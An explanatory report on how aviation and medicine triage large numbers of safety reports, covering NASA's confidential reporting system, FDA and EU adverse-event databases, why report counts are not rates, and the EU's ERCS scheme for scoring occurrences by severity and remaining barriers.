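# How aviation and medicine prioritise large numbers of safety reports, and what this offers for AI incident reports

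## Why reporting systems cannot examine every report equally

A safety reporting system collects accounts of things that went wrong, or nearly did, so that people who were not there can learn from them. Airlines, aviation authorities, hospitals and medicines regulators all run such systems, and the largest take in thousands of reports a day. Staff cannot investigate that many in depth, so they decide which reports to examine first, how deeply to examine them, and which to store without further examination. This is usually called triage, a term borrowed from emergency medicine.

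The best-known American reporting system in aviation grew out of the crash of Trans World Airlines (TWA) Flight 514 on 1 December 1974. The Boeing 727 was descending in poor visibility towards Dulles airport near Washington when it flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in its *Aircraft Accident Report* that the probable cause was the crew's decision to descend to 1,800 feet before reaching the stretch of the approach where that altitude applied. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the Board traced that decision to unclear air traffic control procedures, which had led pilots and controllers to misunderstand each other's responsibilities.

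Another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks earlier. They narrowly missed the mountaintop and landed safely. Their company told its own pilots, but NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains that no system existed for passing such details on to other carriers. *1974 — Dec 1, TWA Flight 514 Flies into Mt. Weather, VA*, on the website US Deadly Events, reproduces a passage of the accident report about the phrase "cleared for the approach". Witnesses from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, testified that they had not known pilots might misread it. The Board found, however, that various organisations had seen a problem with the phrase for several years. Aviation had no common place to send reports, and nobody had the job of comparing them and concluding that the wording had to change.

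The FAA agreed to pay for such a place but did not run it, because pilots are unlikely to admit mistakes to the body that enforces the rules. It turned to NASA, whose researchers designed the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The system opened on 15 April 1976 and still operates.

### What a report is and who files it

A safety report is one person's or organisation's account of an event. It usually combines a few coded fields, such as the date, place, and aircraft type or drug name, with a narrative in the reporter's own words. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warns users of its data that the reports are unverified and reflect only the reporter's observations and opinions.

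Some reports are voluntary. Anyone involved in aviation may report to NASA, which received 8,846 reports in February 2026. Airline and air taxi pilots sent 4,695 of them, private and other general aviation pilots 1,418, flight attendants 1,302 and air traffic controllers 266. Other reports are mandatory. FDA's *Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* summarises the American rules for medical devices. A manufacturer must report when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. Hospitals and nursing homes have narrower duties. They must report deaths to the FDA and normally report serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors and patients may report voluntarily.

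A legal duty to report does not guarantee timely or complete reports. MedTech Dive describes a study in *The BMJ*, a medical journal, of about 4.4 million device reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them within the required 30 days, 4.5% after 31 to 180 days and 9.1% after more than 180 days, while 15.5% had missing or invalid dates. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports.

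Reports also differ in whether anyone came to harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, like the earlier approach to Dulles. NASA's system accepts any incident that someone thought worth reporting, however insignificant it looked. Under the device rules, manufacturers must also report a harmless malfunction if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. Drug databases, by contrast, consist mainly of suspected harm to patients. Harm is the easiest thing to sort reports by, but a system that sorted by harm alone would have given the Dulles near miss the lowest priority.

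### How many reports arrive

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month, and an analyst screens each one. It has received more than 2.3 million since 1976.

Medicine handles reports on a larger scale. The European Union keeps its reports of suspected drug reactions in a database, EudraVigilance. According to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026), the database received nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025 about medicines already on the market. Each report concerns suspected harm to one patient, and follow-ups count as separate reports, so one case can generate several. The whole database holds over 31.2 million reports on nearly 17.9 million cases.

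The FDA handles even more, about 6 million reports a year across all the products it regulates. If reading a report took ten minutes, reading them all would take a million hours, or the full working year of nearly 600 people, before anyone had telephoned a hospital or tested a device. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* states that the agency reviews every device report it receives, but a review can be brief, and capacity for the deeper work that follows is scarce.

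Until 2026 those 6 million reports went into seven separate databases, which together cost about $37 million a year to run. The FDA says it launched a replacement, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), on 11 March 2026. AEMS began with drugs, vaccines, cosmetics and animal food. In its launch announcement the FDA promised to add reports on all remaining products, including medical devices, by the end of May, and to publish reports in real time instead of quarterly. It also plans to use AEMS for consumer complaints and whistleblower submissions.

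The FDA did not move the device reports in May as planned. *eMDR System Enhancements*, an FDA notice to companies that file electronically, scheduled the move for 27 July, after an outage of almost five days. On 21 September the notice still listed the change as upcoming, though that may only mean that nobody had updated it. MAUDE, the old device database, was still in use in August, when *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026) drew on it for July's reports. This is weak evidence either way, since the FDA could have changed its internal processing and left the old public database running. *CDRH New* (2026), the FDA device centre's running list of announcements, contained no notice up to 24 September that the move was complete, so it remains unconfirmed whether the FDA met the July date.

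### A report, a pattern, an issue

Triage can apply to three different things, and a method that suits one of them may be useless for another.

The smallest unit to prioritise is a single report. Reviewers must decide whether an expert should read it today, next month or never, and whether to call the reporter back for details. One report can be enough to act on. For example, any experienced pilot would have recognised what was wrong from a full description of the earlier approach to Dulles.

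A pattern is a group of reports that may share a cause, such as several liver injuries in people taking the same drug. The individual reports may not look alarming. Finding patterns requires comparing reports, and statistics and software help more with that than with judging a single narrative. In drug safety, a signal is information suggesting that a medicine may cause a reaction and that this possibility deserves investigation. A signal can come from a pattern of reports, a single striking case or the medical literature.

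A safety issue, such as the ambiguous approach clearance, is a problem that experts already accept as real or likely and now have to prioritise against other problems. Their decision at this stage depends more on how much harm the problem could do, what a remedy would cost and who has the power to impose it than on what the reports contain.

Almost all the sorting takes place before a committee sees anything. The European figures for 2025 include nearly 1.8 million reports, 1,201 potential signals that the European Medicines Agency's staff reviewed in detail, and 60 confirmed signals that the EU's expert committee on drug safety prioritised and assessed. National regulators, who monitor many medicines themselves, contributed 27 of the 60, so not all of them came from the agency's 1,201.

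### Why counts are not rates

The obvious way to rank products or problems is to count their reports. It is also a poor way. The number of reports that a system should expect about a product is roughly

reports = exposure × events per use × share of events reported

where exposure means how much people used the product. Anyone who wants to know how dangerous the product is needs the middle term. The database supplies only the total on the left. Some invented numbers show how far apart the two can be.

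| | Uses | Events per use | Share reported | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product A, ordinary month | 2,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 10 |
| Product A, after a news story | 2,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 20% | 40 |
| Product B, ordinary month | 200,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 10 |

Product B is ten times as dangerous per use as product A, but both produce ten reports because fewer people use B. Product A's count quadruples after the news story, although the product has not changed. Drug safety specialists call this increase stimulated reporting, which happens when press coverage, a lawsuit or a regulator's warning prompts people to report events they would not otherwise have reported.

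The FDA says that its device reports are not meant for estimating rates, following them over time or comparing one device with another, partly because of under-reporting and a lack of information about how often people use each device. The download files in FDA's *MDR Data Files* contain 862,910 device records for 2015 and 2,888,001 for 2025. Devices may have become less safe in that decade, but more devices in use or stricter reporting by manufacturers could produce the same growth, and the files alone are not enough to determine how much each contributed.

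The count is unreliable even as a tally of events. If a hospital, a distributor, a manufacturer and a patient all report the same event, the FDA's files contain four event records. The count can also be too low. For years the FDA let some manufacturers bundle many events into one summary report. It formally ended that programme in 2019, but *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) describes a *BMJ* study which found that the practice had continued under exemptions the agency never made public. Manufacturers had wrongly described 11% of the summary reports as single events, which hid nearly 12,000 events from the count.

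Ranking by volume also favours problems that are common and easy to code. According to openFDA (2026), the agency's public data service, the most frequently reported device problem from 29 April to 27 August 2026 was an implant failing to fuse with bone, with 172,790 reports. "Pumping stopped" had 28,872. Depending on the pump, one of those reports could be far more urgent than one about a loose implant, but the totals would not show this. Another 72,988 reports carried a code meaning that the reporter had identified no problem with the device or its use.

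Counts are still useful. A sudden rise is a reason to investigate, and a handful of reports of something very unusual can be informative without a denominator, but measuring risk requires other data. An editorial quoted in BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* (2025) calls the device database a useful adjunct but considers active surveillance essential, in which researchers search routine health care records for harm instead of waiting for someone to report it. Those records can also show how many patients had the device and came to no harm.

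### Two ways to get triage wrong

A triage method can miss an important report, leaving a hazard unexamined, or select an unimportant one, wasting experts' time. Two measures show how often a method avoids these errors. Recall is the share of important reports that the method selects, and precision is the share of selected reports that are important.

Suppose that 10,000 scored reports arrive and 100 of them matter. If staff examine only the 200 with the highest scores, they might find 60 of the important reports, which gives a recall of 60% and a precision of 30%. If they lower the cut-off and examine 1,000, they might find 90. Recall rises to 90%, but precision drops to 9%, and staff have examined 800 more reports to find 30 more important ones. This trade-off exists because the scores of important and unimportant reports overlap. For example, a vague two-line report of a grave hazard may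 score lower than a dramatic report that contains nothing new. Moving the cut-off can therefore reduce missed reports or unnecessary examinations, but not both. To reduce both at once, staff need a better score or better information in the reports.

When the number of experts is fixed, a low cut-off for examining reports is not always best, even though a missed hazard can kill 92 people and a needless examination takes only an hour. Every needless examination lengthens the queue, and an important report that waits in it for six weeks may be read too late, as one about the approach to Dulles would have been.

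The two errors also differ in how easy they are to notice. Analysts know when they have spent time on a report that yielded nothing useful, so they can measure precision from their daily work. A report they wrongly set aside looks like every other rejected report. To estimate recall, experts have to examine a sample of the rejected reports, which takes up some of the time that triage was meant to save them.

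## Expert screening of every report at NASA

To handle the volume of reports, NASA has people read each one once and study only a small share closely. Experienced pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers and mechanics choose that share based on what the reporter wrote, without using a score or formula.

### From arrival to publication

Suppose a first officer misreads a chart and her aircraft descends towards high ground before the crew notice. She will probably report this to her airline, which forwards a copy to NASA. In its *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing to the White House budget office, NASA expected 107,100 of the year's 126,000 aviation reports to come through airlines, 18,660 through NASA's website and 240 on paper. NASA stamps each report with the date it was received. According to the FAA's *Business Rules*, NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and reports of crimes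 to the FAA and the Department of Justice, and does not process either itself.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, which has data up to December 2023, describes a procedure in which two analysts read each report within five working days. They first look for any hazard that needs immediate action and then classify the report, according to an archived NASA staff page, *about Our Staff*. NASA's *Program Outputs* lists a defective navigation aid, a charting error and a confusing procedure as examples of hazards, but it also includes "any other circumstance which might compromise safe flight", which leaves nearly everything to the analyst's experience.

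The analysts classify each report by tagging it with one or more types of anomaly. The tags are broad. In 2011, 84.7% of air traffic controllers' reports had the tag for an air traffic control issue, and 62.2% had the tag for a departure from published procedure or policy (Rosenkrans, 2012, *Voluntary Revelations (Expanded Version)*). The first tag is of little use for ranking these reports because it applies to most of them.

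The analysts also look for other reports of the same event and merge them into one record. *Part 135 and Business Operator Low Altitude Events* (Koteskey and Hooey, 2024) describes a business jet's turbulent approach that both pilots reported. The co-pilot thought that the captain had become fixated on the autopilot and not responded to the controller's directions. The captain blamed cockpit noise and trouble communicating with the co-pilot. Either report alone would have suggested that one person was at fault, but together they describe two pilots who had stopped understanding each other.

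Next the analysts decide whether the report deserves a full analysis. As of 2012, five kinds of event always received one: near midair collisions, loss of control, critical equipment problems, severe conflicts on the ground, and controlled flight towards terrain, in which a crew fly their aircraft towards the ground while in control of it. The first officer's descent would probably qualify. Hooey (2021), in *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, adds topics that NASA was following with the FAA at the time. Every report about hazardous materials, drones or Covid-19 received a full analysis, and a watch list included the Boeing 737 Max, cabin fumes and GPS interference. Rosenkrans writes that the analysts choose "subjectively" among the remaining reports.

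An analyst may phone the first officer to clarify something in her account. The analysts then remove her name, her airline and anything else that could identify her. They do this by hand because what identifies a person depends on the context. For example, a rare aircraft type at a small airport can be enough to identify someone. They also make the date and time less exact. They code the event in detail, colleagues check the codes, and NASA publishes the record in a searchable database. NASA returns the top strip of the form, which has her name and address, and destroys the original report.

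The detailed codes let researchers collect events that no single analyst would remember. Koteskey and Hooey retrieved 732 low-altitude records from January 2021 to July 2024, and 653 had a code for human factors.

### Alerts and what became of them

NASA can tell the responsible organisation about a fixable hazard without waiting for the full analysis. It sends time-critical matters as an Alert Bulletin and less urgent ones as a For Your Information notice. Some of both are also discussed at a monthly teleconference with the FAA and others, which covered about 36 items a year as of 2021.

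One notice from 2023 concerned the holding pattern at Gipper, a radio beacon used for navigation. A holding pattern is the racetrack-shaped path a waiting aircraft flies. The pilots' chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the pattern, so a crew following their chart could have turned into airspace where the controller did not expect them. An FAA office confirmed the discrepancy, said it was advising the Chicago control centre, and expected to have the charts corrected by 5 October 2023. Accident statistics would be very unlikely to reveal this hazard, because it was a mismatch between two documents.

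Some alerts lead to a wider search. A pilot reported that the wings of an aircraft with after-market winglets, upturned tips that reduce drag, had oscillated after light turbulence. Hooey reports that the FAA then found about 40 similar incidents and began a formal review of the risk. Other alerts turn out to concern smaller problems than they first suggested. After a notice about ramp procedures at Charlotte airport, the airport found that a ramp controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. NASA could not have known this because it does not verify reports, as its *ASRS Database Online* makes clear, so whoever receives an alert has to investigate it.

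NASA also relies on others to fix the problems, because it cannot order anyone to change a chart, a procedure or an aircraft. The consequences became clear on 29 January 2025, when an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Associated Press' *Pilots have reported repeated close calls similar to fatal collision* describes scores of reports in NASA's database, made over two decades, about near misses and congested skies in the area. Pilots complained repeatedly that military helicopters came too close. Price (2026), in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, told the NTSB's board that several reporting systems, including NASA's, had together received more than 18 reports a year of close calls between aeroplanes and helicopters near the airport. The organisations that could have used these reports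 had limited awareness of them.

The NTSB included in the probable cause the FAA's failure to regularly review helicopter routes and available data, and to act on recommendations. NASA's analysts had at least selected and published many of the reports, so the main breakdown seems to have come after triage, though it is unclear whether NASA also sent alerts about the helicopters. Some of the risks around the airport remained in November 2026, according to the National Academies' *Stronger Aviation Safety Management and Collision Protections Needed*.

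### Why alerts per report is not a hazard rate

NASA received 8,846 reports in February 2026 and issued 36 alerts, or one for every 246 reports. From 2014 to 2023 it issued 1,556 alerts on about 928,000 reports, or one for every 600. The higher rate in February 2026 does not mean that flying had become more than twice as hazardous.

An alert can be based on several reports, or on a single report from the month before. Analysts also send alerts about problems that someone is responsible for and can fix, which helps to explain why a quarter of the alerts in those ten years concerned the condition and maintenance of airport facilities. NASA can easily notify an airport about a worn taxiway marking. A tired pilot may be more dangerous, but there is often no one NASA could usefully notify.

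The denominator is also a problem because it counts reports, not flights. Near Reagan National, one system that tracks aircraft positions recorded an average of 5.6 encounters a month, or about 67 a year, in which an aeroplane and a helicopter came within 500 feet of each other. People reported about 18 close calls a year. The two figures define a close call differently, but they suggest that most such encounters went unreported. A rise in reports can also be a good sign. AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’* reports that NASA called the increase in intake in 2023 an indication of a healthy safety culture.

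### What reporters get in return

Pilots have a practical reason to tell NASA about their mistakes. The FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if all of these conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
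- The pilot can prove that a report went to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot learned or should have learned of it.

The strip that NASA returns is the reporter's proof of having filed a report. A separate regulation bars the FAA from using the reports themselves in enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes.

The best evidence that such protection works comes from air traffic controllers. In 2006, their busiest year of the period, they sent 1,689 reports directly to NASA. Controllers then gained a confidential, non-punitive reporting scheme, which began passing copies to NASA in November 2009. In 2011 NASA received 7,826 reports through the scheme and only 56 directly. Controllers' share of all reports rose from about 1% to about 10%, and NASA officials told Rosenkrans that the reports had also become more candid and detailed. Immunity may not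 explain the whole increase, because the scheme came with a new labour agreement and new local review committees. Still, a more than fourfold rise is hard to explain if controllers had been indifferent to punishment.

Protection also affects what people report. The FAA warns that some people may file reports mainly to reduce their culpability after breaking a rule, although it considers this increasingly rare. Pilots probably have more reason to report flying at the wrong altitude, which could get their certificate suspended, than to report a badly lit runway.

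Anonymity makes follow-up harder. Once NASA returns the identification strip, it cannot find the reporter again, because the record number it keeps is not linked to a person. If three similar reports arrive a year later and suggest a new question, NASA cannot ask the original reporter. An FAA engineer or airport manager who receives an alert cannot identify the reporter even at the start, because NASA sends only de-identified information.

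As of 2012, NASA kept some coded data on every report it received, but it kept the narratives of only the minority that its analysts had selected. An analyst who learned of a new hazard could not go back and search the other narratives for it. General aviation reports have been one exception. By 2021 NASA was de-identifying all of them and had made more than 40,000 available for analysis.

### What the staff can handle

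NASA received 106,087 aviation reports in 2023, or 408 every working day. Two people read each report, which makes more than 800 readings a day before anyone codes a record or makes a phone call. In its 2025 filing, the agency expected up to 130,000 reports that year across its aviation reporting system and a smaller one for railways. That estimate may have been low, since Koteskey and Hooey counted 131,224 reports for aviation alone in the year to September 2024.

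Processing reports costs each of the two systems about $3 million a year, nearly all of it for labour. That is about $24 a report for aviation. The railway system expected only 4,000 reports, so if the two budgets are about equal, it has about $750 a report. In February 2026 NASA raised the ceiling on its contract for analysing reports, according to its contract notice *ASRS AND RELATED REPORTING SYSTEMS* (2026), so funding may now be slightly less limited.

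The time allowed for the first reading has grown. In 2012 specialists read every report within three days and typically took 1.14 days. The limit was still three days in April 2021, according to *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Hooey, 2021). By that October it was three to five days, and the latest briefing gives five working days. Some of this change may only be in the wording, but it is what one would expect if reports increased faster than staff.

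The share of reports that receives a full analysis is harder to establish. InvestigateWest, a non-profit newsroom, put it at 20% and reported a staff of about ten part-time experts. Its article is undated but quotes Bill Voss as head of the Flight Safety Foundation, which places it around 2010. Rosenkrans gives an estimate of 13% for 2008 to 2011, and the FAA's undated rules page gives "less than 20%". NASA's recent briefings do not include a current figure.

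A rough calculation suggests that the share of reports processed may now be much lower. Thirteen per cent of the reports from 2008 to 2011 comes to about 7,000 a year. If the staff could still process only 7,000, that would have been less than 7% of the reports in 2023. Unchanged capacity is a guess, but it has some support, because the system's director at the time said that its funding was flat and that it could not afford to select more.

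### Whether two analysts would choose the same reports

The great advantage of expert readers is that they can notice problems that do not yet have a category. When controllers began using new software for managing high-altitude traffic, NASA's analysts picked up its faults from the controllers' reports without needing a rule written in advance. The programme manager, Charles Drew, said they were "almost like a quality assurance department". Charlie Billings, who helped to develop the reporting system, held that the value of incident reports lay in studying the narratives carefully, not in counting events.

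The disadvantage of expert screening is that outsiders cannot check the analysts' choices. NASA publishes its coding categories, but its briefings do not give a scale or threshold for deciding which ordinary reports deserve a full analysis. They also omit how often the two analysts agree, which NASA could readily measure because both read every report. The briefings do not include an estimate of recall, the share of reports deserving full analysis that the analysts select. NASA could make that estimate only before disposing of the rejected narratives.

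The closest evidence on how consistently analysts judge reports comes from military air traffic control. *Coding ATC incident data using HFACS* describes a trial in which human factors specialists and air traffic controllers received the same training and coded the findings of 14 incident reports with a standard classification of human error. Agreement was low in both groups. Recognising that a chart is wrong is easier than assigning causes to categories, so NASA's analysts may agree much more often about alerts than these volunteers did about causes. But the trial gives reason to doubt that analysts would agree on which reports to study in full, which is a subtler choice. Researchers rarely test the consistency of such coding and publish the results.

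### Set criteria in New Zealand

New Zealand's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) leaves less to the individual reader's judgement. Its dedicated triage team receives both mandatory and voluntary reports. According to the CAA, the team first checks whether an occurrence, its term for anything reported, is relevant and needs further assessment. The team files some occurrences straight away, and analysts elsewhere in the authority can still use them. It places each of the rest in one of three categories, using set criteria that include the type of operation, the actual harm, the potential harm and the barriers that remained to prevent an accident.

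Category 1 reports go directly to investigators. Managers from several teams discuss Category 2 reports and decide which of the authority's powers to use. Category 3 reports usually lead to educational advice or no further action. Unlike NASA, the authority is a regulator, so it can follow up a report with an inspection or a licensing decision. However, American pilots are willing to report their own mistakes to NASA because it is separate from enforcement, and the authority lacks that separation.

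Published criteria make it easier to ask why one occurrence outranked another, but someone still has to judge how bad an event could have been and how many safety barriers were left.

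## Scoring an aviation occurrence by the accident it could have become

The European Union's scoring procedure, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS), is based on these two judgements, how bad an event could have been and what still prevented that outcome. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) sets out the procedure with all its weights and cut-offs. Since 1 January 2023, national aviation authorities and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have had to ensure that the occurrence reports they hold are classified under the scheme.

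An analyst scores an occurrence by the worst accident it was likely to have led to and how close it came to that accident, regardless of whether anyone was hurt. The score is a letter and a digit, such as X3. The letter stands for potential severity, and the digit measures how much protection was left on that occasion. The regulation calls the digit "probability", which is misleading because it does not measure how often such events happen.

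### The severity letter

The analyst starts by choosing the most likely type of accident from ten "key risk areas":

- airborne collision
- aircraft upset, meaning a loss of control that could end in a crash
- collision on a runway
- excursion, in which an aircraft leaves the runway or the area where it is supposed to move
- fire, smoke and pressurisation
- ground damage, away from the runway or during maintenance
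- collision with an obstacle in flight, such as a power line
- terrain collision, in which the crew still had control of the aircraft
- other injuries
- security

She then estimates how many people could have died, mostly from the size of the aircraft. The top category includes aircraft with room for more than 100 passengers and cargo aircraft of equivalent size, even those with only two pilots on board. It also includes any aircraft, even a two-seater, that was over a heavily populated area or a site such as a chemical plant.

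This spares the analyst from guessing how many people would have survived a crash. However, the type of accident limits which letter the analyst can choose. The Commission's table has no row for an excursion with more than 100 possible deaths, so an airliner that nearly ran off the runway can get an S at most. Ground damage can get an M at most. An airborne collision gets at least an I, because the table has no row for one without a possible death.

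| Letter | Possible deaths | Red scores | Yellow scores | Green scores | Value at score 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | More than 100 | X0–X2 | X3–X4 | X5–X9 | 1,000,000 |
| S | 20 to 100 | S0–S2 | S3–S4 | S5–S9 | 500,000 |
| M | 2 to 19 | M0–M1 | M2–M3 | M4–M9 | 100,000 |
| I | 1 | I0 | I1–I2 | I3–I9 | 10,000 |
| E | None, injuries only | None | E0–E1 | E2–E9 | 1,000 |

A sixth letter, A, is for events that had no likelihood of becoming an accident. Authorities may use the colours to decide how urgently to act. Red means high risk, yellow elevated risk and green low risk.

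### The barrier score

A barrier is a technical or human safeguard meant to keep an event from becoming an accident. ERCS has eight, in a fixed order from the design of the aircraft to the last moments before impact. The analyst identifies the barrier that stopped the event, then judges whether each later barrier would still have been there to prevent the accident if that one had failed.

She adds the weight of the stopping barrier to the weights of any later barriers that remained. Barriers that failed or were irrelevant add nothing. Neither do barriers earlier in the order, because the event had already got past them. She then halves the sum and rounds up to get a score from 0 to 9. A sum of 0 means that no barrier was left and the accident happened.

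In each row of the table below, the last two columns show the result for an airborne collision that could have killed more than 100 people, if that row's barrier stopped it and all later barriers remained.

| Barrier | Weight | Sum | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Design of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure, including maintenance | 5 | 17 | X9 |
| 2. Tactical planning before the flight | 2 | 12 | X6 |
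| 3. Regulations, procedures and processes | 3 | 10 | X5 |
| 4. Situational awareness and action | 2 | 7 | X4 |
| 5. Warning systems, and action on the warning | 3 | 5 | X3 |
| 6. Late recovery from a potential accident | 1 | 2 | X1 |
| 7. Protections, including "providence" | 1 | 1 | X1 |
| 8. Low energy (ground damage, excursions and injuries only) | 1 | – | – |

Each score also has a numerical equivalent, so that analysts can add up occurrences. The Commission publishes the numbers as a table, but all of them follow from one formula:

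value = L × 10^(6 − b)

Here b is the barrier score, and L is 1 for X, 0.5 for S, 0.1 for M, 0.01 for I and 0.001 for E. Every extra point of barrier score divides the value by ten.

### Two encounters in which nobody is hurt

Suppose two airliners, each carrying more than 100 people, are converging at the same altitude. The procedures that should have kept them apart have failed, and neither crew has noticed the other aircraft. The collision warning system in one cockpit then tells the pilots to climb, and they do. The likely accident was an airborne collision with more than 100 deaths, so the letter is X. The warning stopped it, which counts 3. If the analyst decides that late recovery and protections both remained, she adds 1 for each. The sum of 5 gives a barrier score of 3, so the occurrence gets X3, which is yellow and has a value of 1,000.

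Now suppose the warning system fails. A pilot sees the other aircraft at the last moment and turns away. Late recovery counts 1 and the remaining protections count 1, for a total of 2. The occurrence is classed as X1, which is red and has a value of 100,000.

Nobody is hurt in either encounter, but the late turn gets a hundred times the value of the encounter that the warning stopped. The milder encounter still gets as high a value as E0, an actual accident that could have caused injuries but nothing worse.

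The airliner that narrowly missed the mountain near Dulles in 1974 would also have scored red if only luck or a late climb saved it. Its score would have been S1 or X1, depending on the size of the aircraft.

### The older scores and their conversion

In about 2008, long before ERCS became law, an industry working group called ARMS developed a method for airlines with similar questions, named Event Risk Classification. *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, describes how it works. The analyst first considers what the most credible outcome would have been if the event had escalated into an accident. She then rates how effective the remaining barriers were and reads off a value from a four-by-four grid. The four cells of the bottom row are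 merged, which leaves 13 values, from 1 for a benign event to 2,500. Airlines can change both the values and the colour bands.

The most credible accident is sometimes less severe than the worst possible one. If an airliner drifts towards the edge of the runway while landing, the worst outcome may be that it breaks up and burns, but the most credible one may be that it stops in the grass with damaged landing gear. An ARMS analyst can score the damaged landing gear, whereas an ERCS analyst who picks "excursion" bases the number of possible deaths largely on the size of the aircraft.

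ICAO's *Event Risk Assessment Methodologies* (2021) presents ERCS as a descendant of the ARMS method that adds key risk areas and a harmonised way of reaching both halves of the score. ARMS users have to develop a barrier model for their own kind of organisation, whereas ERCS has one model for everyone. This makes scores from different countries easier to compare, but the shared model may suit some operations badly. The ARMS idea has also spread outside aviation. *Die Event Risk Classification als neues Werkzeug im klinischen Risikomanagement* (2025), from the German patient safety organisation APS, presents it as a tool for hospitals.

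Air traffic services have a different tool, the Risk Analysis Tool from EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for air navigation. It gives an occurrence two scores. The ground score covers how the procedures, equipment and people of the air traffic system performed, and the airborne score covers how the flight was operated. Together they give an overall severity class, with A the most serious. For years national bodies had graded occurrences in their own ways, and *Harmonisation of Safety Occurrence Severity and Risk Assessment*, EUROCONTROL's guidance, was an attempt to make their grades consistent.

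According to *Risk Assessment of Incidents and ATM Specific Occurrences*, the EU's performance indicators for air traffic service providers include occurrences with a ground score of A, B or C. A severe grade therefore makes a provider's performance look worse, which is a reason for someone other than the provider to check the grade.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/2082* (2021) sets out how authorities convert ARMS and Risk Analysis Tool results into ERCS scores. The letter in each score comes from the type of occurrence and the aircraft's weight class, both of which are normally coded in the report. Only the digit comes from the older tool, from either the ARMS rating of the barriers or the overall class in the Risk Analysis Tool.

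This has two odd consequences. Eurocontrol's "severity" becomes the Commission's "probability", because the Risk Analysis Tool also measures how well the defences held. The airline's opinion about the most credible accident also has no influence on the letter. If its analyst thought the drifting airliner would have ended up in the grass, the conversion discards that judgement and keeps only her rating of the barriers.

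Conversion does not always work. If the report lacks the weight class or the type of occurrence does not match a key risk area, someone has to determine the letter by hand. A report with a ground score but no airborne score also needs manual work. The Commission rules out converting scores for events in the air traffic system itself, such as a radar failure. Successful conversions are also coarse, because both older tools grade the barriers in four levels and ERCS has ten. Authorities that receive scores from any other method may convert them as they see fit, as long as the result is equivalent to an ERCS classification.

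### Assumptions and luck

Much of the procedure's apparent exactness depends on facts that a report may not contain. A pilot who followed a collision warning may never learn whether the other crew had already seen her aircraft. To allow for this, the Commission lets analysts mark a later barrier as "remaining known", "remaining assumed", "failed known" or "failed assumed". But assumed barriers count as much as known ones, and the regulation has no rule for which way to assume when a report lacks the information.

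In the encounter that the warning stopped, the colour depends on that choice. If the analyst assumes that late recovery remained, the sum is 5 and the occurrence is scored X3, which is yellow. If she assumes that it would have failed, the sum is 4 and the occurrence is scored X2, which is red and has ten times the value of X3. The facts and the report are the same in both cases, and a reader cannot tell from the printed score that it depends on an assumption.

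When a report lacks detail, analysts could phone the reporter, if the authority knows who that is, or at least store their assumptions next to the score so that a reviewer can find them. This would be better than telling them to assume the worst, which would fill the red band with thinly described reports, or the best, which would hide hazards that were poorly reported.

Barrier 7 covers protections that reduce the harm or stop an event from escalating, and the Commission's definition explicitly includes "providence", or luck. Counting luck is sensible because it separates a lucky escape from an accident. If two aircraft pass within a few metres and nobody notices until later, no safeguard prevented the collision. The sum would then be 0, the score for an accident that has happened, if luck didn't count. Counting it raises the sum to 1, so the occurrence gets X1, just below an actual collision.

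Counting luck as a barrier that *remained* is harder to defend. In the encounter that the warning stopped, the last of the 5 points comes from barrier 7. For two airliners about to collide at cruising speed, it is hard to see what that barrier could be except the chance that they would have missed each other anyway. An analyst who refuses to count it scores the occurrence 4, which again moves it from yellow to red. The ARMS group was more careful in at least one definition, leaving providence out when it defined the stage at which only successful recovery can prevent an accident.

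The weights also give a late rescue and a lucky escape the same score. A last-second turn with protections remaining has a sum of 2, an encounter that only luck resolved has a sum of 1, and both get X1. Both are red, so this does not affect urgency, but nobody can tell from the scores whether crews are rescuing bad situations or merely surviving them by luck.

### Jumps at the edges

Any scheme that sorts continuous quantities into categories will score some nearly identical cases differently. In ERCS some of the category boundaries are harmless, such as the one between aircraft with room for 100 passengers (S) and 101 (X). Crossing it doubles the value but never changes the colour, because S and X have the same colour bands. Crossing from 19 to 20 possible deaths is worse, because it multiplies the value by five and, at a barrier score of 2, changes the colour from yellow (M2) to red (S2).

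The barrier sum changes the value more abruptly. Raising the sum from 4 to 5 divides the value by ten, but raising it from 5 to 6 changes nothing, because both convert to a score of 3. A barrier with a weight of 1 can therefore change the value tenfold or not at all, depending on the total weight of the other barriers.

The choice of accident type can matter as much. Suppose an airliner taxis past a stopping point and comes close to another aircraft. One analyst may see a possible runway collision with more than 100 deaths, while another may see possible ground damage. The highest letter is X for the collision and M for the ground damage, a tenfold difference in value before either analyst considers the barriers. Ground damage also qualifies for barrier 8, low energy, which can lower the value further.

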